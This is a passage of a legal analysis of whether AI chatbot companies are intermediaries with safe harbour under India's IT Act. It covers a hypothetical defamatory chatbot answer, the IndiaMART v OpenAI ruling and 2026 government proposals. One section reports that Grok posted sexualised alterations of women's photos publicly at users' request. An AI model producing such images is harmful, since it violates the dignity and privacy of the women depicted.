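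The Act applies the definition of an intermediary to each record, and the prompt and the answer are separate records. The user is the originator of the prompt, but not necessarily of every statement in the answer. If a user types "write a news report saying that this doctor was convicted of fraud", the false claim comes from the user, and the company has a much better argument that it is an intermediary. If the user asks only who the doctor is and the answer includes that claim, the claim first appears in the company's output.

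Such an output still has an originator even though it is automated. Section 11 of the Act attributes a record to its originator when it comes from an information system that the originator programmed, or had programmed, to operate automatically. The section does not identify the originator of a chatbot's answer, but its wording fits the company that built the system better than the person who typed the question.

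A company could also rely on the words "any service with respect to that record". Khaitan & Co points out that the broad definition already covers many kinds of business. On the widest reading, "on behalf of another" applies only to receiving, storing and transmitting, so anyone who provides a service relating to a record is an intermediary. The word order counts against this reading, because the phrase comes before all the verbs. This reading would also make a newspaper an intermediary for its own articles, since putting them online is a service.

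The comparison with search engines is harder to dismiss. The definition of an intermediary includes search engines, even though they choose which pages to show, rank them and display extracts. If choosing by algorithm always counted as selecting the information, search engines would fail Section 79(2)(b) in their ordinary work, and Parliament would have had little reason to list them. "Select" must therefore have a narrower meaning, and AI companies can argue that it does not cover what their systems do.

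The usual answer is that a search engine shows people what others have written, while a model writes something new. The Calcutta High Court provisionally adopted this distinction in 2026, according to the law firm JSA (2026). The distinction works well for a chatbot that answers from its training alone, but less well for one that searches the web and quotes what it finds.

### Why "publisher" is not the alternative

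An AI company does not become a publisher under the IT Rules, with the duties they attach, just because it is not an intermediary. The Rules use "publisher" for news outlets and for services that stream films and series. People often assume that a company must be either an intermediary or a publisher, and Mohanty and Sahu write that the IT Act classifies digital services this way. The Guidelines also list "publisher" among the current definitions. But the Rules, not the Act, define the term.

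In defamation law, publishing a statement means communicating it to someone other than the person it concerns. A social network may do this when it displays a user's post, which is one reason it needs immunity. It can therefore be both an intermediary under the IT Act and a publisher in a defamation case.

"Originator" is closer to the opposite of "intermediary" under the Act, because its definition expressly excludes intermediaries. But a claimant does not have to prove that the company is the originator. If the company is not an intermediary for the electronic record in question, Section 79 does not apply, and the case proceeds under ordinary law.

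### The doctor's claim against three services

Suppose first that someone copies the chatbot's false statement about the doctor and posts it on a social network. The network is an intermediary for the post because it hosts the text for the user. This is true even though a machine wrote the words, since they came from someone other than the network. The network satisfies Section 79(2)(b) because the user initiated the transmission, readers chose to visit the page, and the network did not change the wording. It must also have observed due diligence under clause (c).

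The doctor can sue the person who posted the statement. To hold the network liable as well, she would need to prove defamation and also defeat the network's safe harbour, most likely by obtaining a court order for removal that the network ignores. She might also have a claim against the company that runs the chatbot, but that claim would concern the chatbot's original answer to the user, which is a separate record from the post.

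In the second case, the chatbot answers from its model without consulting any web page. The company is probably not an intermediary for the sentence, because nobody gave it the sentence to store or pass on. Even if a court read the definition broadly, the company would struggle to meet Section 79(2). Clause (a) does not help, because the company does more than provide access. The user started the exchange and received the reply, but the model selected the words, and careful due diligence would not make up for that.

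The doctor would still need evidence that somebody else received the statement. If she found it by typing in her own name, the company has so far communicated it only to her, which is not publication in defamation law. She could not assume that anyone else had received it, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. She would also have to show that the company is legally responsible for what its model produced. A criminal complaint would be harder, because criminal defamation requires that the accused intended to harm her reputation, or knew or had reason to believe that the statement would harm it. The company might point to a warning that its answers can be wrong, which does not create safe harbour but could affect how seriously a reader would take the claim.

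In the third case, the chatbot searches the web, finds a page about the doctor, quotes a sentence from it and gives the link. The company has a reasonable claim to be an intermediary for the link and the quotation. Section 79(1) expressly covers a third party's "communication link", the quoted words belong to the page's author, and the service resembles a search engine. Whether the company meets Section 79(2) depends on what "select" means. If a search engine can choose an extract without losing protection, the chatbot should be able to as well, provided it reproduces the words accurately.

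The answer may contain more than the quotation. Suppose the page reported that the police had charged the doctor with fraud, but the chatbot's summary stated that a court had convicted her. The company could still claim safe harbour for the link, but its model produced the word "convicted", so for that sentence the company is in much the same position as in the second case. The doctor should therefore compare the answer with the page. If the page made the false statement, she has a better claim against its author, and she could seek a court order requiring the company to stop showing the link and the extract. If only the summary was false, the link does not help the company much, though it might argue that a reader could have checked the page.

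### When the AI belongs to someone else

So far the company that ran the chatbot had also built the model, but many businesses offer AI that another company developed. DSK Legal's *From Neutral Conduits to Content Architects* argues that a platform may remain an intermediary if it only hosts or gives access to a third party's tool, because the developer controls how the tool is trained and what it generates. The tool's output is then third-party information for the platform, much like a user's post. It is less clear whether a platform that offers its own AI remains an intermediary, and the Mondaq version of the article gives the example of Grok, the chatbot built into X.

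The distinction is sensible, but control is often divided between a developer and its customer. A hospital chain might license a model, write its standing instructions and offer it to patients on the chain's website under a new name. If the chatbot falsely tells a patient that a doctor is a convicted fraudster, the chain can blame the developer's model, and the developer can blame the chain's instructions. The chain has done more than provide access to someone else's tool. The developer can at least identify a customer on whose behalf it acts, which the company in the second case could not easily do, but its model still generated the false statement.

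The Act has no separate categories for developers and deployers. The Guidelines recommended defining these roles and grading each company's liability by its function, the level of risk and whether it observed due diligence. A start-up founder told Mohanty and Sahu that India's competitive advantage lies in applications, and that any regulation of deployers should take this into account.

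## The Calcutta ruling and the government's answers in 2026

On 2 January 2026 MeitY wrote to X's compliance officer in India about the company's own chatbot, Grok. Users were asking Grok to alter photographs of women to make the women appear undressed or in sexual poses, and Grok was posting the results publicly. The ministry told X to remove the unlawful images, review how Grok handles prompts and produces pictures, and report back within 72 hours. It warned that X could otherwise lose its immunity under Section 79.

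The letter mostly treated X as a host. It said that users were misusing the tool and that X had neglected its due diligence, which is an intermediary's duty. The threat to withdraw safe harbour also implied that X had it for these images. However, the demand for a review of Grok only makes sense if X is treated as the company that controls the image generator. MeitY could press X in both roles, but a court hearing a claim from one of the women would have to choose one. X would struggle to call the images third-party information, because Grok posts its replies from its own account.

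### IndiaMART's complaint

The first Indian ruling on whether ChatGPT is an intermediary came from a lawsuit that IndiaMART, India's largest online marketplace for trade between businesses, filed against OpenAI in the Calcutta High Court in late 2025. According to Mohapatra, in *Generative AI*, IndiaMART alleged that ChatGPT's search feature deliberately left out links to its platform while covering its competitors. IndiaMART attributed the exclusion to a report by the US Trade Representative, whose office publishes a list of markets it associates with counterfeit goods.

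In its first order, on 24 December 2025, the court found that IndiaMART had a "strong prima facie case" and accepted that continued exclusion could cause commercial injury, according to Bar & Bench's *Strong case*. It then listed the matter for a further hearing (Sourav, 2025, *Prima Facie Case Made Out Against ChatGPT for Selective Exclusion of IndiaMART*).

On 20 May 2026 Justice Ravi Krishan Kapur refused to order OpenAI to show the links while the case continued. A claimant seeking such an order must normally show a prima facie case, harm that money could not repair later, and a balance of convenience in its favour, meaning that refusing the order would hurt the claimant more than granting it would hurt the other side. According to JSA's *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026), IndiaMART had no prima facie right to visibility on a private AI platform, and the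 balance of convenience was firmly against it.

IndiaMART had complained of selective discrimination, disparagement, dilution of its trademark and unfair trade practices. The judge answered that a third party cannot dictate how a business carries on its trade, according to SCC Online's *Is ChatGPT an Intermediary or an Originator Under India’s IT Act?*. He also held that leaving out the links caused no trademark injury, as Mohapatra notes. That seems right, since a company that omits a trademark has not used it.

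### Why OpenAI denied being an intermediary

Defendants usually want to be intermediaries because the status brings immunity, but in this case the claimant argued that ChatGPT was an intermediary and OpenAI denied it.

IndiaMART wanted to rely on Rule 3(1)(n) of the IT Rules, which requires intermediaries to respect citizens' constitutional rights, including equality before the law and the freedom to carry on a trade. Citizens can normally enforce those rights only against the state, but if ChatGPT was an intermediary, IndiaMART could argue that OpenAI had a similar duty not to discriminate against it.

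OpenAI lost little by denying that it was an intermediary, because nobody was suing it over something ChatGPT had written, so it did not need immunity. It would need immunity if the doctor from the earlier example sued over the false statement that a court had convicted her of fraud, and her lawyers could then quote its position in the Calcutta case. That position would be awkward for OpenAI to explain, but it would not decide her case, since an intermediary's status depends on the record in question and is partly a matter of law.

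Even if IndiaMART had won this argument, Rule 3(1)(n) might not have helped it. An intermediary that breaches the Rules loses its immunity, but the breach does not give a business the right to appear in search results. Rule 3(1)(n) also refers to citizens, and Indian law does not treat a company as a citizen.

### The finding that ChatGPT is an originator

Justice Kapur contrasted ChatGPT, which composes an answer, with a search engine, which directs users to what other people have written. According to SCC Online, the judge found that ChatGPT's generative qualities made it, prima facie, an originator and not an intermediary.

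The Act's wording gives this view some support, because only the definition of an originator mentions generating a message. The difference is not conclusive, since an intermediary may also provide a service with respect to a record.

However, the judge could not establish that ChatGPT is not an intermediary just by calling it an originator. Section 2(1)(za) excludes intermediaries from the definition of an originator, so the reasoning is circular unless the court first decides whether the company is an intermediary. To decide that, the court has to ask whether the company handled the record on behalf of another person, as Section 2(1)(w) requires.

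The user whose prompt causes the answer may also be an originator, since the Act does not say that a message can have only one originator. But this argument hardly helps OpenAI on IndiaMART's facts, because a buyer who asks for suppliers of steel pipe causes ChatGPT to produce a list but does not ask it to leave IndiaMART out.

The contrast with search engines is also weakest for web search, the feature IndiaMART complained about, because there ChatGPT finds other people's pages and links to them. A court could consider those links separately from the sentences around them, much as the Delhi High Court considered Google's advertising on its own in *Google v DRS Logistics*. A finding based on ChatGPT's general ability to generate text does not separate the two, so it is more useful for deciding the doctor's case than IndiaMART's.

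### A question left for trial

According to SCC Online, the judge called the question "complicated and vexed" and said that only a trial with technical and expert evidence could decide it. JSA nevertheless stated the finding without qualification in the title of its note.

The two statements are consistent, because a judge deciding whether to grant temporary relief must form some view of the merits before the evidence is complete. But the second limits how much anyone can infer from the first. The court's change of mind is also a reason for caution, since it saw a strong prima facie case in December but no prima facie right to visibility in May.

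Technical evidence could have shown how ChatGPT finds and selects its links. It might also have shown whether IndiaMART was missing because of the model, an outside supplier of search results, or an instruction written by someone at OpenAI. A deliberate instruction would make it much harder to say that OpenAI was acting on a user's behalf. But the meaning of "on behalf of another person" is a question of law, which technical experts could not have settled.

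There will probably be no trial. IndiaMART appealed, but on 17 November 2026 its lawyer told Justices Debangsu Basak and Ajay Kumar Gupta that the parties had settled out of court and that IndiaMART no longer wished to pursue the appeal. The judges dismissed it as "not pressed" (*Indiamart Inter Mesh Limited vs Open Ai Inc. And Ors*, 2026). The order does not include the terms of the settlement, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT will now show IndiaMART's links.

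It is also unclear whether the original suit, IP-COM/57/2025, has formally ended. The November order deals only with the appeal and a connected application. If the parties settled the whole dispute, nothing would remain to be tried, but the court would still have to dispose of the suit separately.

The May ruling therefore stands, but the judges who dismissed the appeal did not consider whether Justice Kapur was right. His finding is a single judge's prima facie view, which would not have bound him at trial and does not bind other High Courts. Lawyers can still cite it, and courts may find it persuasive because there is little else on the point. The doctor could use it to argue that OpenAI has no safe harbour for what ChatGPT wrote about her.

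### The government's reply to Parliament

Two months after the ruling, a member of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, asked the government whether generative AI systems, including chatbots, are intermediaries. The member also asked whether the government planned separate guidelines to distinguish AI that only gives access to third-party content from AI that generates its own.

Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, said in a written reply on 29 July 2026 that the IT Act is technology-neutral, and that a system's status and eligibility for immunity depend on "the nature of the service provided, the functions performed" and the applicable law, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). This is the clearest statement a named minister made on the subject in 2026.

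The minister's reply is correct but incomplete. It means that some AI companies are intermediaries and others are not, which fits the Act's record-by-record definition. However, the minister did not say which functions count. If a company stores a user's chat history and also writes the answers, the reply leaves unclear whether writing the answers takes it outside the definition. The Act also applies the term to a *person*, so the test is what the company did with a particular record. Describing the "system" as an intermediary makes that easy to miss.

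On separate guidelines, Prasada said only that the government was consulting and would follow the usual procedures for any measures it considered necessary. He also listed the duties that the February 2026 amendment places on intermediaries whose tools generate synthetic media. Those duties would not apply to OpenAI if courts followed the Calcutta ruling, so MeitY has a practical reason not to adopt it, even though the ministry might like AI companies to be held responsible for their output.

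### Reports of an AI law

Unnamed officials have gone further than the minister. In April 2026 they said that a new government body, the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, was expected to push for a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of language models and chatbots. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) quotes one official as saying that these companies "must be held accountable and comply with domestic laws". The framework would apply to every company offering AI tools in India, wherever it was based.

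By July the government was reportedly comparing the IT Act and the AI guidelines to find gaps for a new law to fill. Outlook Business, citing Business Standard and The Indian Express, lists the subjects as including liability for developers of advanced models, synthetic media, data consent, and AI agents that carry out tasks with little supervision. This is a change from the November 2025 Guidelines, whose drafting committee saw no need for a separate AI law.

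These plans would clearly reach chatbots, but it is uncertain how they would treat safe harbour. Outlook Business reports that the government is examining whether AI companies should "continue" to receive intermediaries' protection. That wording implies they receive it now, which the Calcutta ruling provisionally contradicts. If Parliament passed a law "removing" the protection, AI companies sued over earlier outputs might argue they must have had it before. Parliament could avoid this argument by stating that the new provision only clarifies the law.

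Removing safe harbour would also not settle who should pay when an AI system causes harm. Manish Mohta, founder of the technology company Learningspiral.ai, told Outlook Business that liability should be "proportionate and shared among all involved parties", including the developer and the business that uses the model. That would help in the earlier example of a hospital chain that licenses someone else's model. A law would still have to specify how to divide the responsibility, and whether the doctor could recover the full damages from one company, leaving that company to seek a contribution from the other.

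### The November proposal on ranking algorithms

The government's main dispute in the second half of 2026 was with social networks. In September, unnamed government sources said that Meta was no longer a "simple intermediary" but a "service provider" when its algorithms amplify content, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta not a simple intermediary but a service provider* (2026). The Act does not make this distinction, since its examples of intermediaries include several kinds of service provider.

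In November officials suggested amending the IT Act itself. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) quotes a senior official as saying that a network which uses algorithms to rank, promote or suppress users' content "has an active role in deciding its fate". The official said that blanket immunity for such content therefore needed another look. Only messaging services that carry content between users without interfering would be exempt from the change. The officials, who spoke anonymously, said that the discussions were preliminary and that consultations would take time. The ministry did not answer the newspaper's questions.

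The officials' argument revives the distinction between active and passive intermediaries, which the Delhi High Court's appeal judges could not find in Section 79. By relying on an amendment, the officials also partly concede that ranking posts does not already count as selecting the information under Section 79(2)(b). If it did, the large networks would have no immunity to withdraw. An AI company could likewise argue that a chatbot does not select the information when it chooses which web pages to quote, although remarks by unnamed officials carry no weight in court.

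Whether the proposal would cover chatbots depends on which version the government adopts. The official who spoke to Business Standard was discussing social media and user-generated content. Under that version, X would lose immunity for posts its algorithm promotes, but a stand-alone chatbot would be unaffected because its answers are not users' posts. Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech* says the Indian Express described a wider version, which would keep safe harbour only for internet providers, telecom operators and peer-to-peer messaging services. If Parliament enacted that list unchanged, chatbot companies would have no immunity, even for accurate quotations and links. Search engines and web hosts would lose theirs too, which may be more than the officials intend.

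The wider version would also help the doctor if someone copied the chatbot's false claim onto a social network. She could sue the network without first getting a court order to remove the claim, and try to prove that the network was responsible for publishing it.

Officials also want to let people ask platforms directly to remove deepfakes and intimate images published without consent. One official told Business Standard that most such removals currently require a police complaint or a court order, but the IT Rules already require intermediaries to act quickly on users' complaints about nudity and impersonation. The new mechanism would therefore not be the first direct route for victims, though it may be meant to make that duty easier to enforce.

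### Responses, and the business left for December

The digital rights group SFLC.in (2026) responded on 6 November with a statement on the "potential removal" of safe harbour. It also highlighted other proposals under discussion, including closer oversight of social media and a requirement that platforms give advance notice of product changes. This requirement could affect AI companies even if the ranking proposal does not, because a network like X might have to tell the government before adding a new chatbot or image generator.

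Free speech is the most serious concern. Raj, in *India May Scrap Safe Harbour for Social Media Platforms*, argues that it would be unreasonable to expect Google to check every YouTube video before publication, and warns of far-reaching consequences for expression. The proposal would strengthen platforms' incentive to delete doubtful posts, an incentive the Supreme Court tried to reduce in *Shreya Singhal*. The reported motives add to the concern, since The Indian Express, according to Free Press Journal, linked the rethink partly to worry within the establishment that algorithms had amplified Opposition-led narratives over official messaging.

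On the other side, the politician Vinay Sahasrabuddhe (2026) argues from users' point of view in *Social media users also need a safe harbour*. He wants safe harbour revisited because lawmakers devised it in the era of bulletin boards. The age of the idea is a reason to review it, but India's current version dates from 2009, when Facebook and YouTube already existed.

In an order of 15 October in a case brought by the Just Rights for Children Alliance, the Supreme Court called for proportionate penalties such as fines, with the loss of safe harbour as a last resort. It said that losing safe harbour is too harsh for routine breaches and too weak to deter persistent ones, Free Press Journal reports. Fines would be better suited to AI companies than the present system is, because Parliament could impose them whether or not a company is an intermediary.

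None of this had become a bill by early December. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said on 8 October that a consultation paper would appear within a month, but it was still unpublished on 6 December. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

The extended monsoon session ended after Parliament passed bills on redrawing constituencies, according to Hindustan Times' *Delimitation bills passed, Parliament's winter session likely in second half of December* (2026). Outlook India's *Parliament To Meet For 10 Days In Winter Session From Dec 21* reports that the next session is due to begin on 21 December and last ten days. Parliament is unlikely to amend Section 79 in that session, because officials were still promising consultations in November.
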